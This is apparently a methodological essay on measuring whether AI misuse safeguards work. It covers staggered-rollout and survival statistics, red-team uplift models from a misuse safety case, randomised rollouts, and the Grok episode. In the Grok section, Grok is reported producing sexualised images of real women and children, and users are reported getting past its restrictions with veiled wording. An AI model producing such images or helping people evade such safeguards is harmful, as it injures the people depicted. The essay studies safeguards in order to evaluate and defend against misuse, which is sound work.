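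The orthogonal method needs a reasonable model of who adopts. When the researchers replaced the event propensity with a constant, coverage at 2,000 units fell to 38% in the complex case, worse than with Cox. The cruder propensity that pools incidents from the whole study did about as well as the event propensity in these simulations. In a further experiment with 4,000 units and the strongest treatment effects, the event propensity cut the bias by about a third and raised coverage from 83% to 90%, but did not clearly reduce the mean squared error. These gains came with a baseline risk of medium difficulty and disappeared with the steep drop. The true event propensity, which is known only in a simulation, removed nearly all the bias even with the steep drop, so much of the difficulty is in estimating it.

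Small samples can also bias the orthogonal estimates. In a simulation based on the Stanford transplant data, the researchers kept the 103 patients' real characteristics and censoring dates and drew new transplant and death dates from fitted models. Cox regression was almost unbiased. The orthogonal estimates varied about twice as much as the Cox estimates and had a bias of 0.15 to 0.19 on the log scale. Most of this bias came from the 32% of simulated datasets in which one of the training groups for cross-fitting lacked a needed kind of case, such as a death after a transplant among patients with earlier surgery.

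### A bias four times the true effect

*Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* tests ordinary difference-in-differences on the share of people who have had an event. In its simulated data, the treatment makes the event more common, but the comparison group is catching up, as the south did in the earlier example. This biases the estimate downward by about four times the true effect, giving it the wrong sign. In a misuse study, a filter that increased incidents could appear to reduce them.

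Deaner and Ku generated 1,000 datasets for each sample size:

| People | Ordinary method: coverage | Ordinary method: parallel-trends test rejects | Hazard-based method: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 4% | 96% |
| 500 | 27% | 8% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 17% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 58% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 80% | 96% |

With 1,000 people, 92% of the ordinary method's intervals exclude the true value. Yet the usual test for parallel trends before treatment detects no violation in 83% of datasets, because the two groups' shares happen to move almost in parallel before the treatment and converge mainly afterwards.

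The simulations favored the hazard-based method because the simulated hazards satisfied its common-dynamics assumption exactly. These results don't show how it would perform if a new jailbreak raised the hazard in only one region.

### Unemployment benefits in Austria

On 1 August 1989, Austria extended unemployment benefits from 30 to 39 weeks for people aged 40–49 with long work records. Deaner and Ku compared 4,511 people who became unemployed around that date and qualified for the longer benefits with 5,364 who had become unemployed a year earlier. They measured how long each person took to leave unemployment after losing their job. Both groups had the same benefits for the first 210 days, after which the earlier group's benefits ran out.

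Job-finding varies with the seasons, so the researchers reweighted the earlier group to match the later group's starting dates within the year. They also set the start of treatment a week early, in case people with longer benefits began searching less before day 210, but they found no significant effect in that week.

The longer benefits kept more people unemployed. The effect grew after day 210 and faded somewhat after day 273, when the later group's benefits ended too. The estimates under common dynamics and proportional hazards were almost identical. They were similar to those that Rafael Lalive and colleagues published in 2006, using a model of the same reform that specified the shape of the hazard.

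The agreement is encouraging, but the two groups had nearly the same hazard before day 210, so the choice of assumption barely mattered. Comparing two regions with very different misuse rates would be a harder test. A closer parallel would be a company that extends its restrictions on new accounts from 30 days to 39. It could compare accounts opened after the change with accounts opened a year earlier, although a jailbreak that appeared in the meantime would distort the result.

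### Lawyers and Copilot

Meng and Bojinov's main application uses data from a global law firm that had built its own AI assistant and also offered Microsoft Copilot. They asked whether lawyers who started using the assistant became regular Copilot users sooner. The treatment is a lawyer's first use of the assistant, and the event is the lawyer's first week with at least five recorded Copilot actions. Follow-up began on 6 October 2024 and lasted up to 81 weeks.

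The firm's data covered 3,874 lawyers. The researchers excluded 551 who already used Copilot regularly, 1,296 who had already tried the assistant and one who became a regular Copilot user in their first week. Of the remaining 2,026, 1,891 became regular users, 729 after the week they first used the assistant and 1,162 before or during that week. The analysis adjusted for rank, office, practice group and working hours. The table gives the hazard ratios for becoming a regular Copilot user.

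| Method | Senior lawyers (95% interval) | Junior lawyers (95% interval) | Junior ratio divided by senior ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, ignoring when use began | 2.11 (1.81–2.47) | 2.14 (1.59–2.89) | 1.01 (0.72–1.42) |
| Cox, with the correct dates | 1.63 (1.42–1.88) | 1.27 (1.08–1.49) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Orthogonal method | 1.51 (1.28–1.79) | 1.23 (1.02–1.48) | 0.81 (0.63–1.04) |

Ignoring the dates made the assistant's apparent effect much larger and hid a difference between junior and senior lawyers. With the correct dates, Cox regression gave a significantly smaller effect for juniors. The orthogonal method gave a similar point estimate, but its interval included no difference.

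In the Stanford data, ignoring the dates lowered the hazard ratio, because patients had to survive until their transplant. Here it raised the ratio, probably because lawyers can start using the assistant after they become regular Copilot users. An analysis that labels everyone who ever used the assistant as treated from the start can therefore attribute a lawyer's earlier Copilot use to the assistant. The same error can occur with misuse data. If a company adds a filter to accounts because they had an incident, and the analyst labels those accounts as filtered from the start, the filter will seem to cause incidents.

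The corrected ratios may not reflect a causal effect either. Lawyers who like new technology may adopt both tools early, and the adjustment variables do not measure that enthusiasm. The researchers' explanation is that the assistant eases people into AI-assisted work, which they treat as a hypothesis.

### Events in the same week

The firm's data record only the week of each event, so the order is unknown when a lawyer first used the assistant and became a regular Copilot user in the same week. The main analysis counts these events as untreated. Counting them as treated raises the orthogonal estimate from 1.51 to 1.93 for senior lawyers and from 1.23 to 1.78 for juniors. This decision affects the estimates far more than the choice between Cox and the orthogonal method, which changes the two ratios by 0.12 and 0.04.

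The result also depended on which lawyers the analysis included. When it included those who had tried the assistant before follow-up began, the senior ratio was 1.55, close to the main estimate, but the junior ratio fell to 1.05, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.21. The evidence for an effect on junior lawyers is therefore weak.

A misuse study that records only dates could have the same uncertainty. Suppose accounts spend equal time with and without a filter, and have 100 incidents before the day they get it, 20 on that day and 80 afterwards. The hazard ratio is 80/120, or 0.67, if the 20 count as untreated, but 100/100, or 1, if they count as treated, in which case the filter seems to have no effect. Exact times would show which of the 20 happened before the filter was added, and a company without them should report both ratios.

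### How misuse differs

More than 93% of the lawyers had the event, and events were also common in the simulations. In Meng and Bojinov's design, a unit with average characteristics has about an 88% chance of an observed event. In Deaner and Ku's, about 80% of the comparison group members who start without an event have one by the end. Mislabelled dates would cause errors in a misuse study too, but because events were so common here, the sample sizes in the tables are little help in judging how many accounts a company needs.

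If 0.3% of accounts had a first incident, a study of 2,026 accounts would contain about 6 incidents. If those were split evenly between accounts with and without the filter, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio would run from about a fifth of the estimate to five times it. The company would need about 630,000 accounts to match the law firm's 1,891 events. The orthogonal method's need for 1,000 units is better understood as a need for hundreds of incidents, because it estimates the event propensity only from accounts that had one. When incidents are rare, training groups are also more likely to be missing some kinds of cases. The hazard-based method cannot give an estimate under proportional hazards if the comparison group had no incidents before the rollout.

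Neither set of simulations includes a company that reacts to misuse:

| Feature | Meng and Bojinov | Deaner and Ku | A typical safeguard rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines adoption | Fixed characteristics and chance | One group adopts on one date | Often recent incidents or warning signs |
| Effect on a unit's hazard | Constant ratio | Constant difference | May fade as users find workarounds |
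| Links between units | None | None | Users share jailbreaks |
| Start of follow-up | Same for all | Same for all | Accounts open throughout |

The first row matters most. Suppose that in a given month 100 of 1,000 accounts are probing for weaknesses and have a 10% chance of an incident, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. The company detects half of the probing accounts and gives them a filter that has no effect. Accounts with the filter then have a hazard of 10%, while the others average 14/950, or about 1.5%, so the filter appears to multiply the hazard by nearly 7. Adjusting for fixed characteristics such as language or account age cannot correct this if any account can start probing.

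If probing lasts only a month, this distortion disappears from the next month's comparison, but regression to the mean would make the filtered accounts seem much improved compared with their own past. A useless filter can therefore look harmful or helpful, depending on the comparison and how long a risky phase lasts.

### Simulating a safeguard rollout

A useful simulation would start with a company's own accounts, as the Stanford exercise started with real patients. It would keep the accounts' characteristics and their opening and closing dates, then generate rare incidents, many of them from a few persistent attackers. The opening dates matter because accounts that open late have short follow-up. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* shows that adjusting for the entry date does not by itself solve this problem when risk changes over calendar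 time.

The simulated company should also choose adoption dates as a real one would, by reacting to flagged requests or a bad month. Zhang (2026), in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity*, explains that adjusting for the latest outcome may not be enough if adoption also depends on hidden, stable traits. Zhang instead compares units that have similar recent outcomes and similar long histories. In a reanalysis of American family planning programmes, counties with high recent fertility were more likely to get a programme, and this method gave larger estimated falls in fertility than difference-in-differences. Adoption in response to a bad record therefore does not always exaggerate the benefit. The approach could suit products with years of monthly counts, but accounts awaiting a first incident have no earlier incidents to match, so a company would have to match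 them on something else, such as blocked requests.

Some companies add a light filter first and a stricter one if an account remains active, which creates the feedback between usage and treatment described earlier. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) notes that this feedback arises when treatment responds to changing conditions, and that staggered dates alone do not create it. *Causal inference in survival analysis using longitudinal observational data* (2021) reports that in such cases Cox regression does not generally recover the causal effect, even with up-to-date covariates. As alternatives, it examines weighting people by their probability of treatment and analysing the data as a sequence of trials.

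A simulation of misuse incidents also needs to include shared shocks, such as a jailbreak that spreads through one product for several weeks. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) simulated trials in which whole groups switch to a treatment at different times. Its two simplest methods were invalid whenever outcomes had any trend over calendar time. Another version, which compared outcomes only within groups, had a false-positive rate of 15% instead of 5% when groups and periods varied a lot.

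*Accounting for confounding by time, early intervention adoption, and time-varying effect modification* simulates outside events in randomly chosen communities and lets some communities adopt an intervention early. It generates the data from different models than the ones used for analysis, so that no method has the advantage of matching the data exactly. A safeguard simulation could follow this design with a filter that weakens after users find a workaround, or one that changes how many incidents the company detects.

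The company should test each method in simulations with a filter that has no effect and with one that works, to learn how often the method would find a false effect and how often it would miss a real one. The company can also apply its trigger rule to logs from before it had any filter and treat the dates the rule selects as filter start dates. The true effect in these logs is zero, so a method that keeps finding an effect across many such periods is biased under that rule.

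## Red-team tests and randomised rollout dates

Simulations can show which methods fail, but not whether a particular safeguard works. Before release, companies usually check this with red-team tests, paying skilled people to try to get past the safeguard. These tests measure the effort needed, such as hours per harmful request answered, and a company still has to estimate how much misuse requiring that effort would prevent.

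### From red-team effort to misuse deterred

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who would need weeks of an AI assistant's help to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would ask. Each red-team member then tries to get the model to answer them, which gives a curve of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards. The company doesn't ban red-team accounts, because bans would interrupt the search for ways around the safeguards. Instead, it tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, which a separate team estimates.

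The next step, called an uplift model, converts time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards enter through p:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a person makes Q requests per unit of time, so r requests take r/Q. With safeguards, the same progress takes an extra E(r), the evasion time from the red-team test.

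Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and people give up after nine weeks on average. Each week of work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and 0.2 points with no assistant. The expected number of successes a year is then 9 with the unprotected assistant and 1.8 with no assistant. If evading the safeguards takes as long as the work, nine weeks of effort produce only four and a half weeks of progress, and the expected number of successes falls from 9 to 4.5. The protected assistant therefore adds 2.7 successes a year to the 1.8 expected with no assistant, while the unprotected one adds 7.2.

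Only the doubling of the time comes from the red team. The number of attempts and people's patience come from expert judgement, and with 10 attempts a year instead of 100, the 2.7 would be 0.27. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, although a company can choose cautious versions of them. For instance, they assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that novices ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards.

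The test is also deliberately pessimistic, because its red-team members are more skilled than the people they stand in for. This is sensible for setting an upper limit on risk, but it makes the result a poor forecast of the incident rate. The test also doesn't cover casual misuse, and its result can suddenly go out of date. If someone publishes a method that defeats the safeguards for every request, the extra time disappears and the number of successes in the example returns to 9. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, with a month to fix any problem. In their example simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a method appeared.

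A field study can check part of this argument. If the red-team result implies that a filter should halve some kind of misuse, units with the filter should have about half as many such incidents as similar units without it.

### Randomising the adoption dates

The surest way to get similar units is to draw the adoption dates at random. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) separates assumptions that a researcher can guarantee, such as random adoption dates, from those that nobody can. If eight products get a filter on four dates, two at a time, there are 8!/(2!)⁴ = 2,520 possible schedules, and a fair draw makes each equally likely.

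When rollout dates are randomised, a product that has just had a spike in incidents is no more likely to go first than last. Regression to the mean still happens, but on average it lowers incidents equally in the early and late groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison. Hidden causes, such as a product's popularity with people who trade jailbreaks, are also balanced between the groups on average.

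Even when rollout dates are randomised, users may react before the filter arrives, and the filter's effect may change the longer it is in place. The older two-way fixed effects regression can also still give some effects negative weight.

Random dates do allow a more precise estimate than difference-in-differences. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* considers estimates of the form

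(early − late, after rollout) − β × (early − late, before rollout)

Setting β = 1 gives difference-in-differences, and setting β = 0 leaves out past incidents. If the rollout dates are random, the earlier gap is zero on average, so any fixed β gives an unbiased estimate. The best β depends on how well past incidents predict future ones.

Suppose the filter has no effect, and the draw puts products that averaged 16 incidents last month in the early group and products that averaged 10 in the late group. Half of any unusual gap normally lasts into the next month, so this month's averages are 13 and 10. Comparing only this month's averages gives an estimated effect of +3, and difference-in-differences gives −3. Setting β = ½ subtracts half of last month's gap, which gives 3 − ½ × 6 = 0. All three estimates would average zero over many draws, but the variance with β = ½ is a quarter smaller than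 with the other two, the same gain in precision as adding a third more products.

The paper applies the method to a Chicago programme that trained police officers in respectful and transparent conduct, using data on 5,537 officers over six years. The original study reported large falls in complaints, but it mistakenly did not allow for the different sizes of the groups trained each month. A corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints but could not rule out a fall of up to 33%. The more efficient method reduced that limit to 13%.

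The Chicago rollout also shows how training dates can become less random. Officers could volunteer for training before their assigned date, and the data recorded only their actual training dates. Officers in the pilot programme and special units had not followed the random schedule at all. When the analysis included them, a check for differences in use of force before training detected the problem.

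### A protocol for a phased rollout

A company doesn't have to treat its most and least dangerous products alike in order to randomise. It can put the worst group first and draw the order within each group. Suppose it has 24 products and can add the filter to two a month:

1. Fix a cut-off date for the incident data and rank the products by the harm their misuse could cause. Divide them into three tiers of eight.
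2. Schedule the top tier for January to April, the middle tier for May to August and the bottom tier for September to December.
3. Have someone who doesn't manage any of the products draw the dates within each tier, and keep a record of the draw.
4. Before January, write down the incident definition, the exposure measure, the audit sample, the length of follow-up, the estimator and any delay expected before the filter takes effect.
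5. Keep the schedule from users, and tell each product's staff their date as late as is practical.
6. Record both the assigned date and the date the filter actually started, and base the main analysis on the assigned date.
7. State in advance what kind of emergency would justify switching the filter on everywhere, and end the randomised comparison on that day.

The analyst estimates the effect within each tier and then pools the results. The top tier alone has 2,520 possible schedules, which is plenty for a permutation test. If a manager moves one product forward after a bad week, analysing it by its assigned date makes the estimated effect somewhat smaller but keeps the comparison fair. Reclassifying it as early would bring back the bias from selecting products because their incidents had spiked.

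### Tuberculosis clinics in Rio de Janeiro

Medical researchers call a randomised rollout that eventually reaches everyone a stepped-wedge trial. One in Rio de Janeiro measured the time until patients with HIV developed tuberculosis. Lawrence Moulton and colleagues published its statistical design in 2007, and *Effect of improved tuberculosis screening and isoniazid preventive therapy* (Durovni, Saraceni and colleagues, 2013) reported the results.

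In the trial, staff at 29 HIV clinics learned to screen patients for tuberculosis and to give isoniazid, a preventive drug, to those who tested positive for latent infection. Two clinics started every two months from September 2005. Their order was drawn at random from schedules that balanced clinic size, patients' immune health, education and several other characteristics, and only the study's statistician knew it. Follow-up of 12,816 eligible patients ended in August 2009.

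Rates in the table are per 100 person-years, and the intervals are 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Control | Intervention | Hazard ratio | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.31 | 1.10 | 0.87 (0.69–1.10) | 0.73 (0.54–0.99) |
| Tuberculosis or death | 3.64 | 3.04 | 0.76 (0.66–0.87) | 0.69 (0.57–0.83) |
| Tuberculosis, regular attenders only | 1.77 | 1.11 | 0.42 (0.31–0.58) | 0.42 (0.29–0.60) |

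Depending on the row and column, the estimated reduction in tuberculosis from the training is 13%, 27% or 58%. The 13% comes from the analysis that includes every eligible patient and is compatible with no effect. The 27% leaves out 1,982 patients who had no immune cell count on record. They had more tuberculosis than the others and had often joined during the intervention period, so excluding them makes the training look better. The 58% covers only patients who kept attending, and the training may have influenced who did. Durovni and colleagues concluded that the programme significantly reduced tuberculosis and death, while Rangaka and Wilkinson, in *Isoniazid prevention of HIV-associated tuberculosis*, noted that the primary analyses had shown no overall fall in tuberculosis. The first row supports the more cautious reading.

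The hazard model had to handle several problems that a misuse study would share:

| Problem | What the trial did | Equivalent in a filter rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Care improved over four years | Compared patients on the same calendar day | Model updates and new jailbreaks |
| Patients changed status during follow-up | Used an indicator that switched on partway | Accounts that get the filter midway |
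| Patients at one clinic were alike | Gave each clinic its own random multiplier on the hazard | Users of one product sharing a jailbreak |
| Some infections came too early to prevent | Excluded cases and deaths within 60 days of the first visit | Incidents that began before the filter |
| Clinic records missed events | Searched the city's tuberculosis and death registries | Incidents that the classifier misses |

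The 60-day exclusion rule removed 250 of the 725 tuberculosis cases, and 544 of the 838 deaths came from the registry search.

Counting patients as treated only from their first visit after their clinic's start date weakened the randomisation, because those who never came back stayed in the control group. After the last clinics had started, only those patients remained in it. If people who had dropped out of care were more likely to die, this rule exaggerated the benefit. In a misuse study, it would probably understate the benefit, because dormant accounts would add months without incidents to the unfiltered group. Counting every existing account as treated from its assigned date avoids both errors.

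Better screening may also have found tuberculosis that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed, which would hide some of the benefit.

Davey, Hargreaves and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis and reporting of stepped wedge randomised controlled trials*, reviewed this trial along with nine others. They considered its use of calendar time relatively robust, but noted that the trial made no allowance for a delay before the training took effect and didn't show whether the hazard ratio stayed constant. In eight of the ten trials, they thought the effect might change over time, as staff became careless or people got used to the intervention. Only one trial tested for such a change. A study of a misuse filter should include that test, because attackers try to defeat the filter.

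### How many incidents a trial needs

The power of a study of first incidents depends mainly on the number of incidents. The National Academies illustrate this with six designs for HIV prevention trials, which differ in size and length but have the same power. In each, 95 or 96 infections would be expected.

If a trial has d incidents, split about equally between accounts with and without the filter, the logarithm of the hazard ratio has a standard error of about 2/√d. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true value has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Therefore

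d = 4 × 2.80² / (ln HR)²

The last column assumes that 0.3% of the accounts in the study have a first incident.

| Hazard ratio | Reduction | Incidents needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 66 | 22,000 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 247 | 82,000 |
| 0.9 | 10% | about 2,800 | about 940,000 |

These figures assume that accounts are independent, which they are not if the company assigns the filter by product. Suppose products' underlying rates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20%, close to the 22% that the Rio trial found between clinics. In a simple side-by-side comparison of products, the number of incidents needed grows by a factor of

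1 + 0.2² × incidents per product

With 10 incidents per product, the factor is 1.4, so detecting a 30% reduction takes about 346 incidents from 35 products. With 100 incidents per product, the factor is 5, and the trial needs 1,235 incidents from 13 products. No matter how many incidents each product has, the company needs at least about 10 products, because 247 × 0.2² = 9.9. For a 10% reduction, the minimum is about 113 products, which is more than most companies have.

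A staggered rollout can do better because it also compares each product with its own past, which removes constant differences between products. Its power then depends on how much each product's rate fluctuates separately from month to month. For this reason, *Design and analysis considerations for cohort stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2019) explains that power calculations for these trials need more than one correlation. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials* (2025) adds that the schedule, the statistical model and the effect of interest can all change power greatly. No single formula covers every case, so the company should estimate power with the kind of simulation described earlier.

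The Rio results show roughly how much precision is lost when patients are not independent. With 221 and 254 cases, the simple formula for independent patients gives a standard error of 0.092 for the log hazard ratio. The published interval implies about 0.119, so the variance is 1.7 times as large and the trial's 475 cases gave about as much information as 280 independent ones. The researchers had planned for an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction, so they would probably have missed a true reduction of 13%.

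Severe incidents are harder to study because there are fewer of them. If a company's products have 20 a year in total, collecting 66 would take more than three years, and collecting 247 would take 12. The products would have changed completely by then. With only one year's 20 incidents, the company could detect only a reduction of about 71% or more, even if the incidents were all independent.

The company could instead measure a more common outcome, such as conversations in which an audit finds that the model gave usable harmful instructions. The results would be evidence about severe harm only if the filter affects both outcomes in the same way. Red-team tests will remain the main evidence for the rarest harms, and a trial on common misuse can check some of the assumptions behind those tests.

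### The ethics of delay

The obvious objection to such a trial is that some people will be harmed before the safeguard reaches their product. Under the medical ethics rule of equipoise, researchers may run a clinical trial only where there is real uncertainty (Stanley, 2007). If a company already knows that a filter prevents serious harm and has few drawbacks, it shouldn't delay the filter to measure its effect more precisely.

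The usual reply is that the delay would happen anyway. Davey and colleagues note that many trials use a stepped-wedge design because they don't have enough staff to start everywhere at once. The Rio researchers chose the design because it was simple to run and every patient would eventually benefit. Software needs fewer people, and a company can sometimes switch on a filter everywhere in an afternoon. But the company may need trained reviewers for the cases the filter flags, versions for other languages, or time to check that the filter doesn't block people asking for help in a crisis.

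The reply's success depends on whether the trial changes which products wait or how long they wait. Suppose a filter prevents 30% of incidents, and two products have 200 and 180 incidents a month. If the company can treat only one this month, choosing the worse one prevents 60 incidents, while drawing lots prevents 57 on average, or 3 fewer. If the company could treat both now, making one wait a month would allow at least 54 more incidents. If it could treat only one and the second product had just 20 incidents a month, drawing lots would prevent 27 fewer on average than choosing the worse one, a good reason to put the two in different tiers.

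The case for randomising is therefore strong when capacity is short and products carry similar risks, but weak when the study is the only reason for the delay. Not testing can also do harm, because a company that wrongly believes its filter works may put off building a better one.

### Warning messages on a search engine

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised comparison and a before-and-after analysis on the same service, so the two can be compared. The service was Ahmia, a search engine for sites on the anonymous Tor network, rather than an AI system. It blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme.

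For 70 days from 1 September 2025, Ahmia replaced its old warning with nine new messages. One was neutral, and the other eight stressed themes such as the law or the harm to children. Ahmia showed one message a day in a fixed rotation, except on every tenth day, when it chose a message at random each time it displayed a warning. The researchers compared the campaign with the 70 days before it.

| | Warnings followed by a click on a help link |
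|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 8.73% |
| Whole campaign | 15.67% |
| Random days, neutral message | 12.17% |
| Random days, all messages | 15.58% |

The before-and-after analysis found that the odds of a click doubled at the launch. But Ahmia also redesigned the warning page that day, making the help link more prominent. Even with the neutral message, the click rate was 3.4 points above the old rate, about half of the total rise of 6.9 points. The researchers doubt that the message's wording alone explains this gap, which suggests that the redesign contributed. Wording mattered too, since all eight other messages did better than the neutral one on the random days. The best, which stressed harm to children, raised the odds of a click by 76%. Without the random days, the researchers could easily have credited the wording with the entire increase.

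The closest equivalent to a misuse incident in this study is a blocked search, since clicks on a help link don't measure misuse. The study found no detectable change in blocked searches. The odds that a search triggered a warning were 8% lower at the launch, with a 95% interval from 25% lower to 13% higher. The random days couldn't help with this question because Ahmia doesn't track users, so it can't tell whether someone who saw a particular message searched again. Every blocked search also produced a warning, so the study compared different warnings with each other rather than with no warning.

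The interval is wide despite the 19.6 million searches in the data, because searches on the same day are not independent. For this outcome, the study had closer to 140 daily observations.

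## Restrictions and bans studied after the fact

Ahmia could randomise its warnings because it planned the campaign in advance. Most restrictions on harmful uses of AI are introduced in a hurry, so researchers have to work out afterwards who each one covered, when it began, and who could serve as a comparison group.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that applies staggered survival methods to a safeguard on a deployed AI system, and the evidence on real restrictions comes from weaker designs. The nearest matches concern AI at work. *When Less Is More* (2026) follows a company that cut the number of AI queries it required of staff from 200 to 100. Nineteen branches switched in July 2025 and eight more by December, while 15 kept the old target. One outcome is whether an employee uses AI for the first time, so the same design would suit a study of how a filter affects first incidents.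 *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares software developers' monthly output before and after they started using AI, which they did on different dates. Meng and Bojinov's study of lawyers uses a staggered survival method, but its treatment is an AI assistant.

### Grok's image restrictions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users can ask it to alter a photo, and it posts the result in the same public thread. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature for editing real photos, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk posted images that Grok had made, including one of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from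 31 December. Many showed real women, and some showed children, in sexualised poses or with their clothes removed.

X responded in several steps:

| Date | Change | Who it covered | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2026 | X threatened to suspend anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content | Everyone | Everything |
| 8 or 9 January | Grok's public replies produced images only for subscribers | Free users | X's own edit button; Grok's separate app and website |
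| 14 January | The Grok account stopped editing real people into revealing clothing | Everyone | Grok's separate app and website |
| 14 January | X blocked images of real people in revealing clothing where they are illegal | Everyone in those countries | Other countries; Grok's separate app and website |

*X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* is the source for the 3 January warning. Conger and colleagues date the subscriber limit to 8 January, while The Independent dates it to 9 January. Nolan (2026) had reported the limit by 7:05 a.m. New York time on 9 January, in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, so the change may have come overnight.

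The restriction's scope is harder to establish than its date. Grok announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". But only public replies to Grok had changed, and TechSpot found that free users could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the app.

X's statement of 14 January, quoted by DW, extended the block on revealing clothing to paying users. Another passage of the statement, quoted by Cyber Daily, limited all image creation through the Grok account to subscribers. The block based on local law covered both the Grok account and "Grok in X", the version built into the site, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which TechSpot says include the UK. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button, which the quoted passages had not restricted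 for them.

### Why the later figure cannot be subtracted

Several teams measured the misuse, each in its own way:

| Who counted | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours, about 5–6 January | Images that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million, or 8,300 an hour |
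| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 3 million, or 11,400 an hour |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | About 3% of image conversations |

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports Oh's count and dates it only to "earlier this week". The third row comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center classified a random sample of 20,000 images and found 12,995 sexualised ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The three January figures differ by up to 70%, although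 they cover overlapping days on the same account.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled Grok's public replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. In 50,041 of them, Grok had made an image that the researchers could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as misuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05%. Excluding 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%. Images had disappeared from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X had removed them. Even if all of them were misuse, the share would be 5.8%.

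This 3% is not directly comparable to the figure of 6,700 an hour, because it is a share of conversations rather than a count of images per hour. It also can't be converted to an hourly total, because the sample covers an unknown fraction of Grok's output.

Comparing 3% with the 65% that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in January would put both figures in the same units, but their definitions would still differ. A share can also miss the effect of limiting access. Suppose Grok makes 20,000 images an hour, 6,000 of them sexualised, and a subscriber limit removes 90% of every kind of image. The number of sexualised images falls to 600 an hour, but their share stays at 30%.

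Even if counts from before and after the restrictions were well matched, the difference between them would partly reflect the end of a fad. Grok posted about 35,000 images a day before Musk's posts and 490,000 a day afterwards, so some of the rise would probably have faded without any restriction. Fontana and colleagues collected all their data after the restrictions began, and they say they cannot tell whether misuse rose or fell.

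Users also changed what they asked for. Conger and colleagues found that after 14 January, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the later sample, 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a specific request for swimwear, while 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit of some kind. Researchers who counted only bikinis could have concluded that the block was nearly complete.

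In June 2026, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI*, a Ukrainian summary of WIRED reporting, described users getting past the limits with veiled wording. It added that Canada's privacy commissioner had so far seen no evidence that the new limits worked.

### A better analysis by country and subscription

X could learn much more from its own logs, which record each user's country and subscription. Outsiders have little access to them, and X refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Courts may obtain more. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images.

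The most useful window is 9 to 14 January, when Grok's public replies refused images to free users but not to subscribers. The analyst could fit a version of the earlier Poisson model to hourly counts:

log E[N] = log A + α(country, tier) + γ(country, hour) + βD

N is the number of incidents, A is the number of accounts, and D is 1 for free accounts once the limit applies. The term γ absorbs anything that changes misuse by the same percentage in both tiers of one country at the same hour, such as a news story. Exposure should be measured in accounts rather than image requests, because the limit itself reduces requests.

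X should group accounts by the tier they had on 28 December, before the editing feature arrived. Suppose free users make 5,000 sexualised images an hour and subscribers make 1,000. After the limit, the free users who subscribe make 500 an hour and the rest make none. If X groups accounts by their current tier, the free total falls to 0 and the subscriber total rises by half, to 1,500. The model then predicts that the free total would also have risen by half without the limit, to 7,500, so it estimates a reduction of 7,500. With the original tiers, free users go from 5,000 to 500 and subscribers stay at 1,000, which gives the correct reduction of 4,500.

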